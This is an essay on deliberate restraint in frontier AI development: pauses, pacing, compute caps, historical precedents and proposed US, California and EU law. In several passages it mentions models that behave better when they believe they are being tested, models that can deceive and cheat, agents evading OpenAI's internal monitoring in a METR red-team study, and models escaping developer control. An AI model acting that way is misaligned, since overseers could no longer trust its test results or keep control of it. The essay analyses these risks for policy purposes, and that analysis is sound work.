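The evidence supports using AI as an adviser on short-term questions, where its forecasts now match those of very good human forecasters. It also supports using AI to defend software, though nobody has shown that defenders will gain more than attackers. The case for using AI to detect pathogens and check compliance with treaties is plausible, and people can test those tools before relying on them.

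Letting AI make decisions is reasonable for particular tasks where its performance has been measured and people can undo its mistakes. Those tasks may eventually include much of driving and some of medicine. They do not yet include nuclear crises, where simulation results are discouraging and AI has no real-world record.

No evidence supports putting an AI that people cannot remove in charge of managing existential risks. A successful trial would have to leave people able to end the trial, so it could not show what the AI would do after they lost that power.

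## What deliberate restraint means, and where it has been practised

If nobody can show in advance that a superintelligence would be safe, people can decline to build it, or build it later. Restraint means choosing not to build an AI capability that one could build, or choosing to build it more slowly, so a company that stops because it has run out of chips is not showing restraint.

People often argue about restraint with different limits in mind. A limit can apply to training new models, to research into better methods, or to deployment (putting a finished model to use). A limit on deployment can keep a risky model from the public while the company still uses it internally, and the July 2026 incident began in an internal test. A limit on training leaves every existing model in use. A limit on research would be the most fundamental but is the hardest to enforce, because a new method may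 exist only in a few people's heads.

Limits also differ in how long they last and what ends them. A drinker can give up alcohol for good, until a liver test comes back normal, or just for January. They can also cut down, or keep drinking while making sure they are able to stop. Each choice has a counterpart in AI. The table includes the limits on computation that the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes in *Keep the Future Human*.

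| Form of restraint | Example | What it limits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent renunciation | A promise never to build superintelligence | Training and research | Nothing |
| Ban until conditions are met | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Ban until conditions are met | Aguirre's caps, March 2025 | Computation used to train and run a model | Regulators raise the caps if safety allows |
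| Timed pause | Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | A date, at least six months away |
| Pacing | Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | The speed at which capabilities grow | Safety work catches up |
| Ability to stop | Employees' statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply |

### From a six-month pause to pacing

The 2023 letter asked for a narrower pause than many people remember. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it would not have covered other AI research or products already on the market. More than 30,000 people had signed by the time the six months ran out, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but no frontier developer had announced a pause in response. A timed pause has a clear end, but the danger may be just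 as great when it ends.

Aguirre's caps have no end date. They would start at 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) for all the computation that goes into a model, and at 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. A top gaming graphics card of the time would take about 96,000 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, while a data center running at the speed cap would take 116 days. The speed cap exists because people cannot supervise a system that thinks far faster than they do.

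Caps on computation are easy to measure, but computation is only a rough guide to danger. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, a developer could match today's results after five years with about a hundredth of the computation, and regulators would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold to restrict the same capabilities.

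Aguirre wants "Tool AI" instead of superintelligence, which would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Narrow systems like AlphaFold could deliver many of AI's benefits, though probably not all of them, and more slowly.

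The 2025 statement directly addresses the danger but offers no way to measure it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates. The full text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a single sentence that does not specify who would decide that scientists agree. Experts' estimates of the risk now differ so widely that the ban could last for decades, which would make it hard to distinguish from renunciation.

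Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposes three steps, which need not come in strict order: outside evaluators working inside each company, safety standards and limits on speed shared by companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He does not specify a maximum speed.

Pacing might even allow faster progress than today's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball, who signed the employees' statement, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate well above the present one. The signatories fear what happens once AI does all of its own research, and by "slower" they mean slower than progress would be at that point. Another supporter, Daniel Eth, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

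### Restraint as one of three safety factors

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three factors that safe development depends on. The other two are safety progress, the ability to make each new level of capability safe, and risk evaluation, the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but published the essay in his own name in March.

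Each factor depends on the others. Seeing a danger helps a developer little if it cannot stop. A developer that can stop but cannot judge the danger will stop at the wrong time, and one that makes no progress on safety will face the same danger when it starts again.

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety work takes time, and at some stage there may not be enough time to do it. Anyone who accepts this possibility but refuses ever to slow down is in effect accepting that they will die if it happens.

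Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", or halting development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Halting everything is simpler, and he accepts that it might be all that governments can manage at first. But red-lighting alone gives nobody a way to decide when to continue. He prefers something closer to aircraft certification, in which a developer presents its evidence and a neutral body decides. Every later model would also have to pass, so this kind of restraint has no single end point.

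The standard could also change with circumstances. If secret projects were catching up, regulators might sensibly approve a careful developer's next model on weaker evidence than usual. For the same reason, Carlsmith criticizes advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety, or who would pause over a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast that risk is falling.

### Why the ability to stop matters before anyone uses it

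Carlsmith is most confident about what he calls "building the brakes", which means preparing to stop in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the next generation of models will be too dangerous to build without a long pause. Halting now would remove that danger, but there is a three-in-four chance that the delay would be unnecessary. People who could stop at short notice would delay only if tests showed that they needed to.

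This works only if the tests are good. If they caught the danger 80 percent of the time, there would still be a 5 percent chance of going ahead by mistake (0.25 × 0.2), which is far too high if the mistake can't be undone. At 99 percent reliability, the chance falls to 0.25 percent. But some models already behave better when they think someone is testing them, so 99 percent reliability isn't a safe assumption.

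Governments also cannot count on being able to stop later. *The Closing Window* (June 2026) examines how world events and changes in AI development could make restraint harder by the time governments want it. For example, the caps Aguirre proposes would become much harder to enforce if ordinary computers could run dangerous models. Keeping restraint possible therefore takes work now, even for people who hope never to use it.

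Some people think the time to stop has already come. After the Hugging Face attack, Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on capabilities, even if others carried on, because each laboratory that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. Mowshowitz did not agree, but wrote that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. His post also reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause.

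### What the time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with it. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study them to learn how such behavior arises. He believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

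That is a good argument about alignment research, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent 2023 writing laws and training inspectors, and neither task required a deceptive model. Amodei himself says that more time for public debate would be good.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a more concrete list. He would use the time to learn to read models' inner workings, give independent auditors practice, investigate individual cases of bad behavior in depth, and prepare for engineered diseases. He also wants AI to do much more of the alignment research.

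Carlsmith thinks the best use of the time gained by a pause is to automate alignment research, because human alignment researchers are few and slow. The AIs doing this research would need data centers and would have to be capable enough to help, so a rule that shut down all advanced AI would also stop the research it was meant to make time for.

Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they doubt that people are currently intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any method that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, apply it to people and then wait for those people to do the research. Copying a human brain in software might be quicker once the technology existed, but by one estimate he cites, fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Smarter people could also seek power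 for themselves.

### When a delay is worth most

The first years of a delay probably bring the most safety, because researchers solve the easier problems first. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and halves with each year of work. The first year removes ten percentage points of risk, but the eighth removes less than 0.1, which is about what humanity's other dangers add each year under the earlier assumption.

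Carlsmith concludes that an ideal pause would be worth at least a few years and perhaps many more. He also questions Bostrom's assumption that people alive today have a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. Bostrom bases his figure on an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away, so Carlsmith's figure is better for judging a short delay. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years.

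It is harder to say when the delay should begin. Bostrom would wait until the dangerous system exists. One reason to start sooner, which Carlsmith mentions, is that a late pause would keep the world at a stage where AI may already help people make biological weapons. A late pause would also leave little room for error if AI is improving quickly.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several come from bad timing or design.

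If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Governments could reduce this risk by tying the pause to what models can do instead of a date. That requires agreed tests, but a model can gain an ability before anyone has written a test for it.

Warnings can also go unheeded without any disaster following, which makes the people who gave them look foolish. The public may hold this against them, even though a 10 percent risk of disaster means no disaster nine times out of ten. So far, unheeded warnings have not ended calls for restraint. Nobody paused in 2023, yet the 2025 statement was more demanding and attracted more signatures, and by 2026 the heads of leading companies were calling for slower progress.

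A third problem is overhang, the unused hardware and methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a two-year ban covered only large training runs, methods could become eight times as efficient before it ended. If the stock of chips also doubled each year, developers would end the ban with 32 times their initial effective computing power. *We're Not Ready* describes how such a partial ban could end in much faster progress than there would have been without it, and in a fiercer international race.

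But the chips and methods would have improved without a ban too, so a jump would normally take AI only to roughly where it would have been anyway, unless the end of the ban set off a rush of new investment. Progress might also be slower during the ban, because researchers need computing power to test ideas and investors would have less reason to buy chips. Society would more certainly miss the experience of living with the models in between. Regulators could restore some of that experience by lifting the ban in stages. Five doublings of the permitted computation, six months apart, would spread a 32-fold jump over two years.

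Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Even without such wavering, each generation of decision-makers might be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and so postpone the launch again. An expiry date would help, but it could bring back the problem of restarting before anyone is ready.

Aguirre is less worried by a long wait, because humanity can always build superintelligence later but cannot undo a disaster. Building it later would not help the people who died in the meantime, however. Carlsmith doubts that a permanent ban is possible. If methods kept improving at the rate above, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects international limits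 on computation to hold for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but is much less hopeful about decades.

### Whether humanity ever holds back

Technologies that are possible and useful do not always get built, though many people assume they do. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* gives examples, including radiological weapons, weather weapons and dozens of nuclear weapons programs that governments canceled voluntarily. Such cases are easy to overlook because few people remember weapons that were never built. *We can prevent progress* points out that funding, costs and regulation all affect how fast a technology develops, and that slowing it a great deal is often enough.

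AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people who work on AI safety apply a double standard, because they respond to the enormous difficulty of alignment with enormous effort but treat the difficulty of slowing down AI as a reason not to try. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that trying would work, and past attempts at restraint are better evidence of that.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to keep the riskiest experiments off limits and to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated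 danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. It lasted only about seven months, the field was small, and its leaders had called for the halt. They also offered a way to continue, which Carlsmith would call a green light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the danger seemed smaller. Competition soon strained the system. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified.

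**Human reproductive cloning.** When Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, human cloning suddenly seemed possible. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for it within weeks, and dozens of countries have since outlawed it. The United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never offered proof.

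This restraint has required little sacrifice, because few people want a clone, infertile couples have other treatments, and most cloned animal embryos die. The Chinese scientists who announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. That same year, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, despite a broad consensus against such experiments, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Strong disapproval had stopped almost everyone, but stopping almost everyone would not be enough for a technology that could end humanity the first time it went wrong.

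President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons program in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

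The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Carlsmith sees a parallel with secret research on AI methods, which a government could also hide in ordinary-looking offices. Most members of the treaty seem to have complied, but biological weapons are hard to aim and control, so many governments gave up something they hardly wanted.

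The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb in history. This burst of activity after a voluntary pause is roughly what people who worry about overhang would predict.

A 1963 treaty lasted longer. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could readily detect them, but allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The three countries moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. Yet from then until the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are confirmed to have carried out nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of sensors makes secret tests difficult, and the older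 nuclear powers already have data from about two thousand explosions.

**The spread of nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries promised not to build the bomb and accepted inspections, while keeping the right to nuclear power. Export controls and American promises to defend allies also helped. South Africa secretly built six bombs, but dismantled them before joining the treaty.

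The treaty did not stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It also did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb, whose combined stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. An AI agreement that stopped new developers but let the leaders continue would have the same weakness, and the leaders are the most likely to build superintelligence.

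### How AI differs

| Technology | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Small at first, later very large | Hard | A small but growing number of laboratories |
| Human cloning | Small | Hard before a birth | Specialized clinics and laboratories |
| Biological weapons | None, but the equipment has civilian uses | Hard | Many states and some private groups |
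| Nuclear explosions | Almost none | Easy, except for very small ones | States with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear weapons programs | None for bombs, large for power stations | Moderate, because they need large plants | States with advanced industry |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Easy for big data centers, hard for new methods | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |

The most discouraging difference is that none of these cases kept people away from something very profitable for long. Recombinant DNA became the basis of a large industry, but only after scientists had lifted most of the restrictions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty separated the profitable use of nuclear technology from the dangerous one, as Aguirre hopes to do with Tool AI. That separation is harder for AI because the general-purpose model that writes a company's software may also be able to attack a network, whereas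 a power station cannot explode like a bomb.

AI hardware is easier to detect than AI research. Aguirre compares computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. Research into better AI methods is more like biological weapons research, since a small team can do it in secret. A limit on AI would probably hold best if it covered hardware first, as the 1963 test ban treaty covered the nuclear tests that other countries could detect.

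More encouragingly, fewer organizations can train a frontier model today than could splice genes in 1975, and most of them answer to the governments of the United States or China. This advantage will shrink as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. The Asilomar scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, but they agreed that the danger was worth stopping for. AI developers and governments have not yet reached that agreement about AI.

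## What companies and national law would have to do

A government can limit the companies in its own country without waiting for other countries. Most frontier developers are American, so American law could cover most frontier work. Restraint inside one country would require seven things, and none of them is fully in place in early December 2026.

| Condition | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
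| Measurable triggers | California and the EU regulate models above a set amount of training computation, but no figure obliges anyone to stop | Partly met |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic has let some in voluntarily | Partly met |
| A regulator able to block a model | The EU can take a model off its market; the US government acts case by case | Partly met |
| A limit on the speed of AI-driven AI research | One company's 14-day experiment | Missing in law |
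| Permission for rivals to agree on a slower pace | Ordinary competition law still applies | Missing |
| Liability for harm | Ordinary negligence and product law | Partly met |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Rules in California and the EU, with gaps | Partly met |

### Triggers

A rule has to specify when it applies, or each company will decide that for itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A company can work out before training begins whether a model will cross these thresholds, but like Aguirre's caps, they would have to fall as methods improve.

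Anthropic has suggested basing the government's power to block a model on the harm the model could cause. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

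California uses similar figures to define the risks that companies must assess and report. In Anthropic's draft, the figures would limit what the government may stop, but the word "imminent" matters more. The July incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Yet Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator who shared that fear might struggle to prove that the harm was imminent, even if it was foreseeable.

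Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a better arrangement, using computation to determine which models outsiders must test and the test results to determine which of them the government may block. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Someone would still have to decide which results count as failing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

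A trigger is of little use if only the company can tell whether a model has reached it. On September 12, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank regulators already station supervisors inside some banks in this way. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

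A test at OpenAI suggests that close access helps outsiders find gaps in a company's monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks examining how OpenAI watches its own agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Someone who saw only the finished models would probably have missed this. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

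A company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily. Senator Adam Schiff argued for a legal duty on every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The White House's September accord relies instead on promises, including one of oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

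Auditors have a reason not to upset the company that hires them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

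### A speed limit on AI-driven research

Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous, but they don't slow development as long as models pass their tests. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

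The effect of a 60-day delay depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they do work that would take 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30. They never lose the full 60, because they keep working with the previous model, but the losses add up over several generations.

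Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to calculate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The longer delay is about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

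A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last. In its own estimate, the AI Futures Project makes what it calls a generous assumption, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Enforcing the rule would also require evaluators inside the company who could see which model its researchers were using.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests stronger stopgaps, such as a six-month wait or a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

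### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has started with a wait of 14 days, which it describes as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model before going on, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

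The AI Futures Project estimates a far smaller gain in safety time. It simulated recursive self-improvement under many different assumptions, and the median result was that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A six-week delay can shrink to days because Anthropic has delayed only one training run while its research continues. The run that starts in January can use whatever the company's researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Nobody can yet check the model's assumptions about how fast research will accelerate, so the estimate is better evidence for "days rather than weeks" than for an exact number.

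In the same model, the 14-day wait is more effective. If developers kept to it throughout the acceleration, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but they used the same model, so their results are not independent confirmation.

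Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the slower speed to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

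The measures have some value beyond the days they save. Anthropic gets practice at holding a model back, and its rivals see it accept a disadvantage, which matters if each company is waiting for a sign that others will be careful too.

Critics had already asked for more. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they are unlikely to all want the same remedy. Anthropic's delay addresses only a small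 part of the accusation, because the company still intends to train the model.

OpenAI's public position is less specific. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. OpenAI also says it slows down when needed, but without a published schedule or threshold, outsiders cannot tell when that would be.

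### Agreements between rivals

If no company wants to slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together, but in the United States that might be a crime. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is a classic example. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison.

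A good motive is not a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that anyone who disagreed should ask Congress to change the law.

Each company may still legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, and companies may lobby together for regulation. Sharing safety research is usually lawful too. An agreement between two companies not to train larger models for six months would be much riskier legally. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

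Congress could exempt agreements on safety and pace from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Companies might use an exemption to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals, so it should be narrow, expire after a set time and require officials to attend the companies' meetings. If a law set the same limit on the pace of development for every company, they would have less need for agreements.

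### The power to block a model

The US government has already shown that it can restrict frontier models. In the summer of 2026 it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's. In December Hashim and colleagues described a proposed licensing system as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". But that approach depends on one administration's choices, so the next could end it, and companies cannot know in advance what standard they have to meet.

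Three proposals in Congress would put the power into law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Announced on December 3 by Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
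| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Limit on the speed of progress | None | None | The regulator could impose one |

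SAFE AI goes furthest. It covers both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties.

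Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. The best forecasting bots took less than 18 months to go from clearly losing to professional forecasters to matching them.

None of the three is close to passing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was the lead sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act when it was introduced in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but he has not formally joined the revised version. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that are unfinished when this Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

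Other members of Congress want simpler measures. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators did not expect Sanders's proposal, or the other AI safety bills then before them, to advance. A kill switch would help in an emergency only if someone noticed the emergency first, and OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

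### California and Europe

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 gives California information but no power to block a model, and companies write their own plans, so a company could comply by following a weak one. Amodei, whose company supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, wrote in June that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California enforces the law will still matter elsewhere.

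On December 7, California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and mandatory emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A federal law could block these measures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes another draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which would, for three years, override state laws on AI model development.

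The EU has more power over sales than over development. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Even if the Commission stopped an American developer from selling in Europe, the developer could still train its next model in the United States and use it there.

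### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even where no regulation applies. American courts can already award damages for negligence, but they have little experience with harm done by an AI agent that acted against its developer's wishes. SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm outsiders. A House Democrat has floated a separate draft that would make it easier for victims to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

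Amodei wants to keep existing liability and argues that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both think liability is not enough on its own. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if one worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of the cost. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore works best against smaller accidents, where it may also push companies to fix faults that could later cause a large one.

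### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower protections also cover people who report breaches of the AI Act.

This protection may not cover disputes like one at OpenAI. On October 9 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny this and accuse the company of putting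 its interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, California's law protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not clearly cover an employee who confides in a private evaluator. If evaluators are to work inside companies, staff need to be able to answer their questions without fear of being fired. A law could protect staff who do so while punishing anyone who leaked a model or trade secrets to a competitor.

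### Capture and paperwork

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Large developers have the most expertise and lobbying money, and they can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies the company had advocated since June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but by November 30 Amodei was writing that states should be free to go further in most areas. That change is welcome, but it also shows why legislators should not let a developer write the law.

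A government that can block models could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. Published standards and a right of appeal would protect against both dangers, though appeals take time.

Westover objects that regulation may produce documents without making AI safer. Many proposals rely on a safety case, a company's argument to outside auditors that its model will not cause harm. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve weak cases, and companies would continue as before with official approval.

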